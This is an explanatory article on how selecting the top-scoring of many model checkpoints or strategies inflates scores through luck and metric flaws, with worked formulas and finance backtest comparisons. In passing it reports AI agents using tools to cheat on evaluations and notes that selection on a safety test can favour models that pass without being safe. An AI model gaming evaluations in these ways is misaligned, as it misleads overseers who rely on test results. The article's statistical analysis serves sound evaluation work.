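# How Selecting Among Many Model Versions Can Game a Flawed Metric Without Intent

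## How choosing the best-scoring version can game a test

AI developers usually produce many versions of a model, score each on a test and keep the one that scores best. Every test is an imperfect measure, so the winning version usually ranks first partly because of luck and partly because of faults in the test. This can happen even when neither the developers nor the model cheats.

Suppose a team saves 30 copies of a chat assistant during training. Afterwards, it tests each copy's helpfulness on 500 questions of the kind users ask, with a second AI model marking each answer out of 100. Unknown to the team, the marking model gives slightly higher marks to long answers than to equally good short ones. Copy 19 gets the highest average, 73, compared with 70 for a typical copy, so the team ships it and reports that score. Nobody wanted longer answers, and the test played no part in the training,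 but the shipped assistant is wordier than most of the other copies and its score overstates how helpful it is.

Each saved copy is a checkpoint, which records the model's weights (its internal numbers) at one moment in training. The team could have used the same method to compare 30 prompts (the text a model receives, including any standing instructions) or 30 hyperparameter settings (choices people make before training starts, such as the size of each learning step). Here, a "variant" is any such candidate, a "trial" is one scoring of one variant, and the "winner" is the variant the team keeps.

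A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Held-out data are examples that developers keep out of training, or out of model selection, so that they can check a model on unseen data. Sampling error is the variation in scores that comes from which questions a test happens to contain. Copy 19 would have had a somewhat different average on another 500 questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that a leaderboard score is only an average over a small set of tasks, so picking the highest score rewards luck as well as ability.

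### How realistic the case is

Developers routinely choose among checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied training runs with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 percentage points above the worst. The developers of PLaMo 2, a Japanese language model, saved and scored a checkpoint after every 0.25 billion tokens (word fragments) of one late training stage (*PLaMo 2 Technical Report*, 2025). They used two tests, one for finding a fact in a long text and one for general Japanese writing, because the best checkpoint on the first might have become worse at the second.

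Some developers blend checkpoints as well as choosing among them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open Nvidia model, describes averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints to address benchmark scores that fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Across 12 benchmarks, the best average outscored the matching single checkpoint by two to four points. Choosing the best average is also a form of selection, so a little of that margin may be luck.

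Some real tests also reward length. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, awards points for each checklist item an answer satisfies, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) therefore deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. On a version of the test for clinicians, with a smaller deduction, the correction lowered one model's score from 56.6 to 54.0.

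AI judges also tend to favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question under the same judge and found that, on one set of questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. That alone does not prove a fault, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a study of spoken dialogue systems, offers a partial check. It found that human judges favoured longer responses by 12.9 per cent and AI judges by 17.3 per cent. Usefulness can hardly explain the AI judges' stronger preference if the human judges knew what was useful to them.

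### Luck and flaw

Two different things pushed copy 19 to the top. A simple sum keeps them apart:

*S* = *Q* + *F* + *E*

Here *S* is a variant's score. *Q* is its target quality, which the test is supposed to measure, in this case helpfulness. *F* is what the variant gains from a metric flaw, meaning that the test consistently rewards something else, such as length. *E* is random error. A team that keeps the variant with the highest *S* will tend to get one with a high *Q*, but also a high *F* and a high *E*.

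Suppose copy 19's three-point lead consists of half a point from real helpfulness, one point from wordiness and 1.5 points from selection luck, meaning a favorable draw of questions. If the team writes 500 new questions of the same kind and has the same model mark the answers, copy 19's expected score is about 71.5, because the new questions have a new *E* that averages zero. The gap between the old score and the expected new one is the inflation of the winner's score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use "inflation" in nearly the same way, for a program's score on the questions used to select it minus its accuracy on held-out ones.

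Chang and colleagues ran this kind of check on real checkpoints. They split each test in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint of the run, which a developer could have kept without any testing. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the apparent gain was therefore luck. They averaged over 75 training runs and 200 ways of splitting the questions, so the result does not depend on one unusual split, though most of the runs were small ones on mathematics. A program could check the answers, so wordy answers had little chance of earning extra marks.

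The team would learn much less from asking copy 19 the same 500 questions again. Its answers might be worded differently and its score might change a little, but these would still be the questions that happened to favor it.

Fresh questions do not correct the other fault, which is that the marking model gives long answers higher marks. Copy 19 still writes long answers, so its new score includes the same extra point for wordiness as the old one. A careful team that runs the check will correct 73 to 71.5 and conclude that copy 19 beats a typical copy by 1.5 points, but one of those points comes from padding. Using 50,000 fresh questions would not help, because the team would only get a more precise measurement of a score that still rewards length.

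Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with AI judges scoring pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models. The target was the average verdict of three judges under five wordings of the instructions. A standard 95% confidence interval from one judge and one wording should contain that target 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time, worse than with 100 comparisons, because the interval had narrowed around a result skewed by one judge's tendencies. Averaging several judges corrected the intervals but could not show whether the judges were right. Messing says that requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

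*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example of this problem. An analyst fits a model to data from randomly assigned treatments, then picks the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The data are sound, the model is accurate on average, and the analyst splits the sample as textbooks advise. Yet the predicted outcome matches the best that any treatment could achieve, while the real outcome is zero. This happens because the model has the wrong form and its error is largest for the treatment that gets picked.

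The team therefore needs a different measurement to expose a flaw in its metric. OpenAI estimated its length correction by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the scores changed. That works for a flaw somebody already suspects. A more general precaution comes from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members include the United States, Japan and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to compare automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample. But if people also favour long answers for poor reasons, that comparison will miss some of the flaw.

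This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) quotes its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms. One of these, the regressional form, requires no second party and no bad intent. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy for a goal also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable.

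One critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, replies that this is not Goodhart's law, because height, though an imperfect guide to skill at basketball, remains just as good a guide after a coach has picked the tallest players. The reply is persuasive when a high score is due to luck. The helpfulness test ranks checkpoints no worse after the team has chosen one than before, and the mistake is to treat the winner's score as an accurate measure of its quality. The reply is less persuasive for length, which can stop being a sign of quality. Informative answers tend to run long, so length and quality go together in ordinary samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this example to explain how selecting on a score that partly reflects length can yield longer answers that are no better.

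### Training, leaks, cheating and concealment

Unintended selection means choosing a model variant in good faith by its score, when that score partly reflects luck or a flaw in the metric. Several other things can also inflate a model's score, and people often confuse these causes.

Training on the metric is closely related to selecting by it, but can do more damage. If the team had used the marks as a training signal, training would have changed the model's weights, and the model could have grown wordier with every step. Selection changes no weights. Copy 19 would be the same model if nobody had run the test, and it can be no wordier than the wordiest of the 30. Training has no such limit. In simulations of simple artificial environments, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents increasingly hard on a flawed reward; in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then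 fell. Adaptive search is harder to distinguish from training, because earlier scores influence which variants come next. The systems that Hu and Tang study rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. Their weights don't change, but a small bias toward length could build up over many rounds.

Leaked test questions can also inflate a score. If the questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, the model may have learned the answers, and NAAIMES warns that such a model can score higher than it would on unseen questions. Fresh questions can expose both leaks and selection luck, so a drop in score does not by itself tell the team which one it has found. The number of variants helps a little, because selection luck requires at least two candidates, while a leak can inflate the score of a single model. Keeping the questions secret helps against leaks but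 does not reduce selection luck, since Xu and colleagues observe that the bias in a top score comes from sampling noise and persists on private benchmarks.

A model can also cheat knowingly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found that AI agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations, and it built software to search its old test transcripts for cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant use the label "adversarial" only for cases where an agent with goals of its own undermines the measure. Copy 19 doesn't fit that label, because it wrote long answers before anyone tested it and would have kept writing them if the team had shipped copy 7. But a team that looks only at scores may also unintentionally pick a variant that does cheat knowingly.

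Suppose a second team has the same 30 checkpoints, the same test and the same top score of 73, but knows that the score overstates the model's ability and hides the other 29 scores for that reason. Its published result is identical to the first team's. The expected inflation is also the same, because it depends on how many variants were compared and how noisy the test was, not on motive. Messing calls picking the best of many private variants "benchmark hacking" and applies the term to Meta's 27 private versions of Llama 4, but the same calculation applies to an honest team.

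Statistics can therefore show that a score is too high, and sometimes by how much, but not that anyone intended it to be. An investigator would need other evidence of intent, such as internal messages, a plan written before the tests, or what the developers told people about the losing versions. In a 2013 paper that Messing cites, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken similarly argued that multiple comparisons can mislead even scientific researchers who never went on a "fishing expedition" for a good result.

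### Why finance is a useful comparison

The same effect occurs wherever people keep the best of many noisy measurements. Hu and Tang cite animal and plant breeding and the A/B tests companies use to compare versions of a product. Xu and colleagues mention clinical trials and auctions, where the "winner's curse" has long been studied.

Finance has an advantage over most of these as a guide to AI testing because investors can see how the chosen version performs afterward. An analyst can write hundreds of trading strategies, backtest each one by simulating it on past market data, and keep the one with the best record. The strategy then trades with real money at prices nobody had when it was chosen, and its returns measure what the investor wanted in the first place. Live trading can reveal both faults in the winner's record. If the best strategy was merely lucky on past prices, new prices will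 not repeat the luck. If the simulation left out trading costs, the metric is flawed, and the broker's bill would reveal the flaw, while running the same simulation on other old prices would not.

A chat assistant produces no such figure after release. Users may complain about long answers or stop using the assistant, but nothing like an account balance measures how helpful copy 19 is. The comparison is also imperfect on the trading side, because markets change and rivals copy strategies that work, so a strategy can disappoint after launch even if its backtest was sound.

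## The mathematics of picking the highest score

How much luck, flaw and quality selection adds to the winner's score depends on how much each varies from one variant to the next. If the marking model gave every copy of the chat assistant three extra points, the team would publish a score three points too high but would still pick the same copy, because selection depends only on the differences between scores.

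Suppose that quality *Q*, the flaw's contribution *F* and random error *E* are independent of one another, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) across the variants. Let *q*, *f* and *e* be their standard deviations, and *s* the standard deviation of the score. Variances of independent parts add:

*s*² = *q*² + *f*² + *e*²

If a team scores *N* independent variants and keeps the best, the winner's expected lead over the average variant is *m*(*N*) × *s*, where *m*(*N*) is the expected value of the largest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one.

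The lead divides among the three parts in proportion to their variances. With normal parts, each extra point of score brings on average *q*²/*s*² of a point of quality, *f*²/*s*² of flaw and *e*²/*s*² of luck. The winner's expected gains are therefore:

- quality: *m*(*N*) × *q*²/*s*
- flaw: *m*(*N*) × *f*²/*s*
- luck: *m*(*N*) × *e*²/*s*

### How fast the maximum grows

The largest of *N* draws falls below some value *x* only if all *N* do, which happens with probability Φ(*x*)^*N*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single draw falls below *x*. Differentiating gives the distribution of the maximum, and averaging over that distribution gives

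*m*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*

where φ is the bell curve itself. A computer can evaluate the integral directly. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) does so for the distance between the smallest and largest draws, which by symmetry is twice *m*(*N*). For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the formula (0.2069 ln ln *N* + 0.942)⁴, which covers anything from two draws to a hundred million.

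| Variants, *N* | *m*(*N*) | √(2 ln *N*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The last column is a common rule of thumb. The chance that a normal draw exceeds *x* shrinks roughly like e^(−*x*²/2), so *N* draws should produce about one above *x* when *x* is near √(2 ln *N*). The rule overshoots at every size in the table, but it correctly shows how slowly the highest score grows with *N*. Most of the effect comes from the first few variants. Ten are enough for a lead of one and a half standard deviations, but doubling the lead expected from 50 variants would take more than 150,000.

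### Fifty variants on 500 questions

Suppose 50 variants average 80% on a test of 500 questions, each marked right or wrong. The sampling error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 percentage points, so *e*² is 3.2. Let quality and the flaw each have a standard deviation of one point. Then *s* is √5.2, or 2.28 points, and the winner's expected lead is 2.25 × 2.28, about 5.1 points. The team can expect to publish a score of 85.1%. About 1.0 point of the lead comes from quality, 1.0 from the flaw and 3.2 from luck (the parts are rounded). The same variant would average 82% on 500 fresh questions and 81% on a test without the flaw.

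A longer test changes the split.

| Questions | Winner's lead | Quality | Flaw | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.05 |

With 50,000 questions, luck has almost no effect on the scores, and the team gets a variant that is better but also more flawed. Random error had partly hidden the variants' differences in both quality and flaw, and a more precise test reveals both. The same thing can happen when a developer picks a model by its result on a safety test, where part of *F* may be a tendency to pass the test without being safe.

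Fixing the flaw in the marking therefore helps more on a long test than on a short one. If the team removed the flaw, the winner's expected gain in quality would rise only from 1.0 to 1.1 points with 500 questions, but from 1.6 to 2.2 with 50,000. A gain of 2.2 points is close to the 2.25 the team could expect if it selected among these 50 variants using a perfect measure of quality.

Testing more variants doesn't change the share of the lead that comes from luck. With 1,000 variants and 500 questions, the expected lead is 7.4 points, and 62% of it still comes from luck. The extra testing improves the quality of the team's model by about 0.4 of a point but raises its published score by 2.3. These results all depend on how large the real differences between variants are. Chang and colleagues split-tested checkpoints and found that their apparent advantage nearly vanished on the held-out half,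 as it would for variants with *q* and *f* close to zero.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts worked out much of this for business choices. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler showed that a company that picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. They called this the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their basic examples. When all the projects have the same true value, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three projects and 1.54, which is *m*(10), with ten.

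The name seems to come from that paper, according to Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published similar work on decision trees a year after that paper, without knowing of it. The older winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the contractor who bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated its cost. Gelman adds that the optimizer may still be making good decisions. In the example above, picking the top scorer gains a point of quality over picking at random.

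Ben-Haim gives a proof of the curse that needs neither normal distributions nor independence. Let A be the variant with the highest estimate and B the variant that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B is the same variant whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its overestimate averages zero, and A's must therefore average zero or more.

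For a benchmark, the "true value" in this theorem is the expected score on fresh questions, which is *Q* + *F*. The theorem therefore shows that expected inflation is never negative, whatever the size of the flaw.

Luck adds less to the winning score as the true differences between alternatives grow. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with a simulation of three alternatives whose true values are evenly spaced. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects an error in that simulation. When neighboring alternatives differ by one standard deviation of the estimates, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally printed. It falls to 0.21 at a spacing of two standard deviations and 0.07 at three.

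The misprinted figures appear to be correct values of a different quantity. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates three quantities that people tend to confuse: how far the winner's estimate exceeds the winner's own true value, how far it exceeds the true value of the best option, and the regret, which is how much the chooser loses by not picking the best option. The first always equals the sum of the other two. At a spacing of one, Smith and Winkler's chooser picks wrongly 27% of the time and loses one or two units each time, so the average regret over all choices is 0.32. This equals the difference between the correct figure, 0.54, and the printed one, 0.22, which suggests that the original column holds the second quantity instead of the first.

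The distinction also affects whether a team should correct its scores. Regret depends only on which variant the team picks, and in simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking by the uncorrected averages worked best. Corrections help a team forecast how its winner will perform, but they make the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that the team can no longer tell whether the winner beats the version already in use.

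Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior expectation using Bayes' rule. In the 50-variant example, the correction multiplies each variant's lead by (*q*² + *f*²)/*s*², or 0.38, which lowers the winner's 85.1% to 82%, its expected score on fresh questions. The correction preserves the ranking if every variant faced the same number of questions, but otherwise it can change the order. For example, a score of 88% on 100 questions shrinks to 80.9%, while 84% on 500 questions shrinks only to 81.5%, so the second variant is the better choice despite its lower score.

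*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of intelligent agents, calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat: "just use Bayes!" Ben-Haim objects that the difficulty is where to get the prior. In simulations reported in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a Bayesian correction with the right prior worked best of all the methods, but it did worse as the true average effect moved away from the assumed one, because it pulled good results down too far. A hybrid that trusts the prior less beat the raw estimates throughout that test. The problem is harder with a flawed metric. To recover quality alone, the team would have to multiply the winner's lead by *q*²/*s*², or 0.19, but however often it scores the variants on the same test, it can't learn how much of the stable differences between them comes from *q* and how much from *f*.

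### When variants share their errors

The example assumed that luck affected each variant's score independently. In practice, all 50 variants answer the same questions, and checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same ones wrong. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores together without changing their ranking.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, a company chooses between two projects of equal value, and each project's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the company picks it. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen project's estimate is right on average. The average error is likely to fall between these two cases when estimates share an input, such as the amount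 of oil in a field that a company could develop in several ways.

If the errors of every pair of variants have the same correlation *r*, each error consists of a shared part, with variance *re*², and a private part, with variance (1 − *r*)*e*². Only the private part affects which variant wins, so the only change to the formula is that (1 − *r*)*e*² replaces *e*² in the calculation of the lead. If *r* is 0.5 in the 500-question example, luck falls from 3.2 points to 1.9, while quality and flaw rise to 1.2 each. If *r* is 0.9, the split is the same as with 5,000 questions and independent errors. Like a longer test, correlation reduces luck and strengthens selection for the flaw. The shared part still makes the published score uncertain, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

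This can also be expressed as an effective number of trials. If 50 equally good variants have errors with a correlation of 0.5, luck raises the top score as much as it would among about 11 independent variants. With a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent number is between two and three. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which is used in finance to test strategies chosen from many trials, relies on a count of this kind.

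Xu and colleagues prove that when models are equally good, luck inflates the top score by an expected amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, whatever the correlations between models. Their planning rule is that a benchmark needs at least about (δ/ε)² tasks to keep this expected inflation below ε, where δ is the expected maximum of the models' per-task noise. For 50 equally good variants that average 80%, with independent errors, keeping the inflation below one percentage point takes about 8,100 questions. A correlation of 0.5 between the variants' errors halves that number.

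### When the flaw depends on quality

Quality and flaw are seldom independent. Since informative answers tend to run long, a test that overpays length will often give its extra marks to good variants. If *c* is the covariance of *Q* and *F* (positive when they rise together), the winner's expected gain in quality becomes

*m*(*N*) × (*q*² + *c*)/*s*, with *s*² = *q*² + *f*² + 2*c* + *e*²

On the 50,000-question test, the gain is 1.6 points when quality and the flaw are independent. It rises to 1.9 if their correlation is 0.5, because the flaw helps the good variants win, and falls to 1.1 if the correlation is −0.5.

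Selection lowers quality on average when *c* is negative and larger in magnitude than *q*². Suppose the flaw has a standard deviation of two points, twice that of quality, and a correlation of −0.6 with quality, as it might if padding crowded out useful content. The winner of 50 then gains an average of 3.9 points from the flaw and loses 0.3 points of quality. The team would do better choosing at random, and a longer test would make the bad choice more reliable.

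Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study the same normal case but raise a score threshold instead of fixing the number of variants. They assume that quality varies more than the flaw, and find that each point of score reflects more quality when the two have negative covariance. This is consistent with the calculation above. When flaw and quality offset each other, scores bunch together, so the best of 50 has a smaller lead, but if a variant does get far ahead, more of its lead comes from quality.

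They also prove that, among variants above the threshold, the correlation between score and quality falls toward zero as the threshold rises. They call this case "benign" because average quality keeps rising. On a leaderboard, the top group can therefore be much better than the rest even though the order within it is little help in identifying the best model.

Zero covariance between quality and error isn't enough to make a metric safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) constructs a case in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Variants within one standard deviation of average quality get very noisy scores, and all others get scores equal to their quality. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre variants with lucky errors. The paper gives the limit of expected quality as zero, the population average. The limit should be one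 standard deviation above that, because a variant at the top of the noisy band needs a slightly smaller error to reach a given score. The main point still holds, because expected quality levels off as selection becomes stricter, whereas it would rise without limit if quality and error were independent.

### Rare, large flaws

So far the flaw has been a matter of degree, like wordiness, but scoring programs can also have bugs that affect few variants and raise their scores a great deal. Testing more variants can then make the result worse. Suppose one variant in a hundred triggers a bug that adds ten points to its score, while the others get scores equal to their true quality, which has a standard deviation of one point. The winner's expected gain in quality is about 1.4 points with 10 or 50 variants, 1.1 with 100, and only 0.8 with 200, because a pool of 200 contains a bug-triggering variant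 87% of the time, and that variant wins whatever its quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal, as opposed to regressional, where the winner is just somewhat worse than its score. In the extremal form, the relation between score and goal changes at high scores. They compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. This form also requires only selection, but *Embedded Agency* points out that it is harder to foresee, because the metric may have worked well over the whole range that people had observed.

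With 500 variants, the expected gain recovers to 1.1 points, because several variants now trigger the bug and the best of those wins. But the recovery depends on the bug always adding the same ten points. If some bugs add 10 points, a few add 100 and a rare one adds 1,000, the variant with the biggest bug will win, and its quality will hardly matter.

A distribution like that is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of variants scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all variants as the threshold rises. They also prove that if the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality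 rises without limit.

To score six points above average, a variant of average quality needs six points of error, while a variant one point better needs five. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of one, an error of at least five points is about 290 times as likely as one of at least six, so a high score is strong evidence of quality. If the chance of a large error instead falls with the cube of its size, the better variant is only 1.7 times as likely to reach that score, and only 5% more likely to reach a score 60 points above average.

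This can get worse when the flaw depends on quality. In one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, a heavy-tailed flaw tends to be largest where quality is lowest, and the expected quality of the top scorers falls to its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish this "strong" Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the metric too far harms the goal, from a "weak" one, in which it is merely useless.

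Kwa and colleagues tested whether real metrics have heavy tails by examining two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. They scored 30,000 strings of random word fragments with each model, and used one of them, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and so light-tailed, but an outlier among Starling's scores for random strings left it unclear whether those had heavy tails. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't guarantee that more selection is safe. Earlier experiments had found that true quality fell under heavy optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because error and quality were not independent.

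A percentage score cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it stops at 100. Kwa and colleagues suggest treating a bounded score as heavy-tailed if it follows such a distribution closely enough over a wide enough range. On a test where models average 80%, a bug can add at most 20 points, which is far more than the one-point differences in quality in the example. Scores with no ceiling, such as a trading profit or a program's speed-up, allow larger errors. Capping them has a drawback, because a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

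### Why adaptive search reaches further

These results all concern variants drawn from one fixed population, where the slow growth of *m*(*N*) limits the effect of selection. Adaptive search avoids that limit by shifting the population. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the best-known form, evolutionary selection, in which each generation descends from the highest scorers of the previous one.

Suppose a team can run 50 trials on the 50,000-question test. If it draws 50 variants at once, the winner gains about 1.6 points of quality and 1.6 of flaw. Suppose it instead runs five rounds of ten, making each new round's variants by slightly changing the previous round's winner. If each round's variants spread around their parent as widely as the original ones did around the average, every round adds about 1.1 points of each, and the final winner gains 5.4 of each. That assumption is generous, since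 most changes to a good program make it worse. Still, the example shows that the number of trials is a poor measure of how much selection has taken place when earlier scores shape later variants.

The balance between quality and flaw can also shift over successive rounds, because useful improvements tend to run out while padding an answer remains easy. If the standard deviation of quality among new variants fell to 0.3 points and that of the flaw stayed at one, each further round would add 11 times as much flaw as quality. Gains from luck can also accumulate if every round uses the same questions, because selection keeps changes that happen to suit those questions.

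Search can also reach variants that independent draws would practically never produce. Random samples are a poor way to explore the extreme tail of a reward model, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a 1,000-step directed search that repeatedly altered a text to raise its reward. The chat model Llama 2 would write the best text from this search with a probability of about one in 10^582. That text's reward was a modest 2.2, compared with 0.3 for Llama 2's ordinary output, so the search had found no serious bug in the reward model even at such low probabilities.

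Training against a reward is the limiting case of selection, with a small adjustment at every step. Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why it can raise the true reward at first and lower it later. They represent every possible behavior of an agent as a point in a many-sided solid, in which the true reward and the flawed one each define a direction of improvement. As long as the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the flawed reward's direction at first raises the true reward too. Eventually the agent reaches a face of the solid and cannot continue in that direction, so it has to move along the face in whichever direction still raises the flawed reward. This new direction may lower the true reward. The risk grows with the angle between the two rewards and with each further face the agent reaches.

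## Finance's tests for strategies picked from many trials

To estimate how much luck contributed to a strategy's record, an outsider needs to know how many versions the analyst tried before choosing it. Investors seldom know this number, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complain in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that analysts almost never report it. Economists and mathematicians have developed several tests that correct a strategy's record for this selection. Some need only the number of trials, while others need the full record of every strategy the analyst discarded.

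### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A trading strategy is a rule for buying and selling. One popular rule, the moving-average crossover, is to hold a stock whenever its average price over the past few days is above its average over a longer period. An analyst must choose both periods, and usually also an entry level, an exit level and a maximum loss. Each combination of settings is a variant. A backtest adds up the profits and losses a variant would have made at past prices.

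Analysts often rank variants by their Sharpe ratio. This is the average return above that of a safe asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the safe asset by 0.04% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. To compare strategies that trade at different frequencies, analysts annualize the ratio by multiplying it by the square root of the number of return periods in a year. With 252 trading days, a daily ratio of 0.05 becomes an annual ratio of 0.79.

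The Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero and its returns are independent and normally distributed, the annual estimate has a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*, where *y* is the number of years of data. Adding years reduces this error, to about 0.45 after five years, but switching from monthly to daily prices does not.

### Minimum backtest length

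Suppose an analyst tries *N* independent strategies, none of which has any skill. The best of them will still show an average Sharpe ratio of *m*(*N*)/√*y*, where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum from the previous section. Bailey and colleagues solved this for *y*. To hold the lucky maximum down to some level *L*, the analyst needs at least

years = (*m*(*N*) / *L*)²

They use an approximation that a spreadsheet can handle:

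*m*(*N*) ≈ 0.423 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.577 Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718 *N*))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below 99% of the time. For ten trials the approximation gives 1.57, close to the exact value of 1.54.

When *L* is 1, seven trials require about two years of data, 45 require five years, and 1,000 require 10.6 years. Even a simple strategy can have many variants, since seven settings with two options each make 128. On one year of data, the best of 128 unskilled strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6.

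When an analyst runs 45 independent trials of worthless strategies on five years of data, the best ratio averages 1, but a few very high values pull that average up, and the chance of reaching 1 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that an analyst who goes beyond 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.

An analyst can use the formula for planning before running any backtests. It assumes that the trials are independent, so it overstates the data needed when the strategies resemble one another. It also does not measure how well the winner did. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still be overfit, meaning that the strategy has been fitted to accidents of past prices.

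A lucky backtest can look convincing. The same paper generates about four years of random prices and tries 8,800 versions of a rule that trades on a fixed day of each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the other 8,799 gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. But over four years, the best of 8,800 independent strategies with no skill would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average. The paper's best version probably scored lower because many of the versions held the stock on the same days.

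*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) reports 400 runs of a similar simulation. The winners' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 for the prices used to choose them and on zero for new random prices. The drop can be larger in a single run, as in an example from *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016), where the winner's ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18 on new prices.

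### The deflated Sharpe ratio

An analyst with a finished backtest wants to know whether this particular winner did better than luck would explain. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a statistic that allows for both the number of trials and returns that do not follow a bell curve. It starts from a threshold, the Sharpe ratio that the best of *N* unskilled strategies would be expected to reach:

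*SR*₀ = √*V* × *m*(*N*)

where *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

*DSR* = Φ( (*SR* − *SR*₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃ *SR* + ¼(*g*₄ − 1) *SR*²) )

*SR* is the winner's observed ratio and *T* is the number of returns in its record. All the ratios must be for a single return period, such as a day. The skewness, *g*₃, is negative when big losses are more common than big gains. The kurtosis, *g*₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more frequent. Negative skewness and high kurtosis enlarge the denominator and so lower the result. This penalizes strategies that earn small, steady profits and occasionally lose a great deal, because a short record may contain few of the losses.

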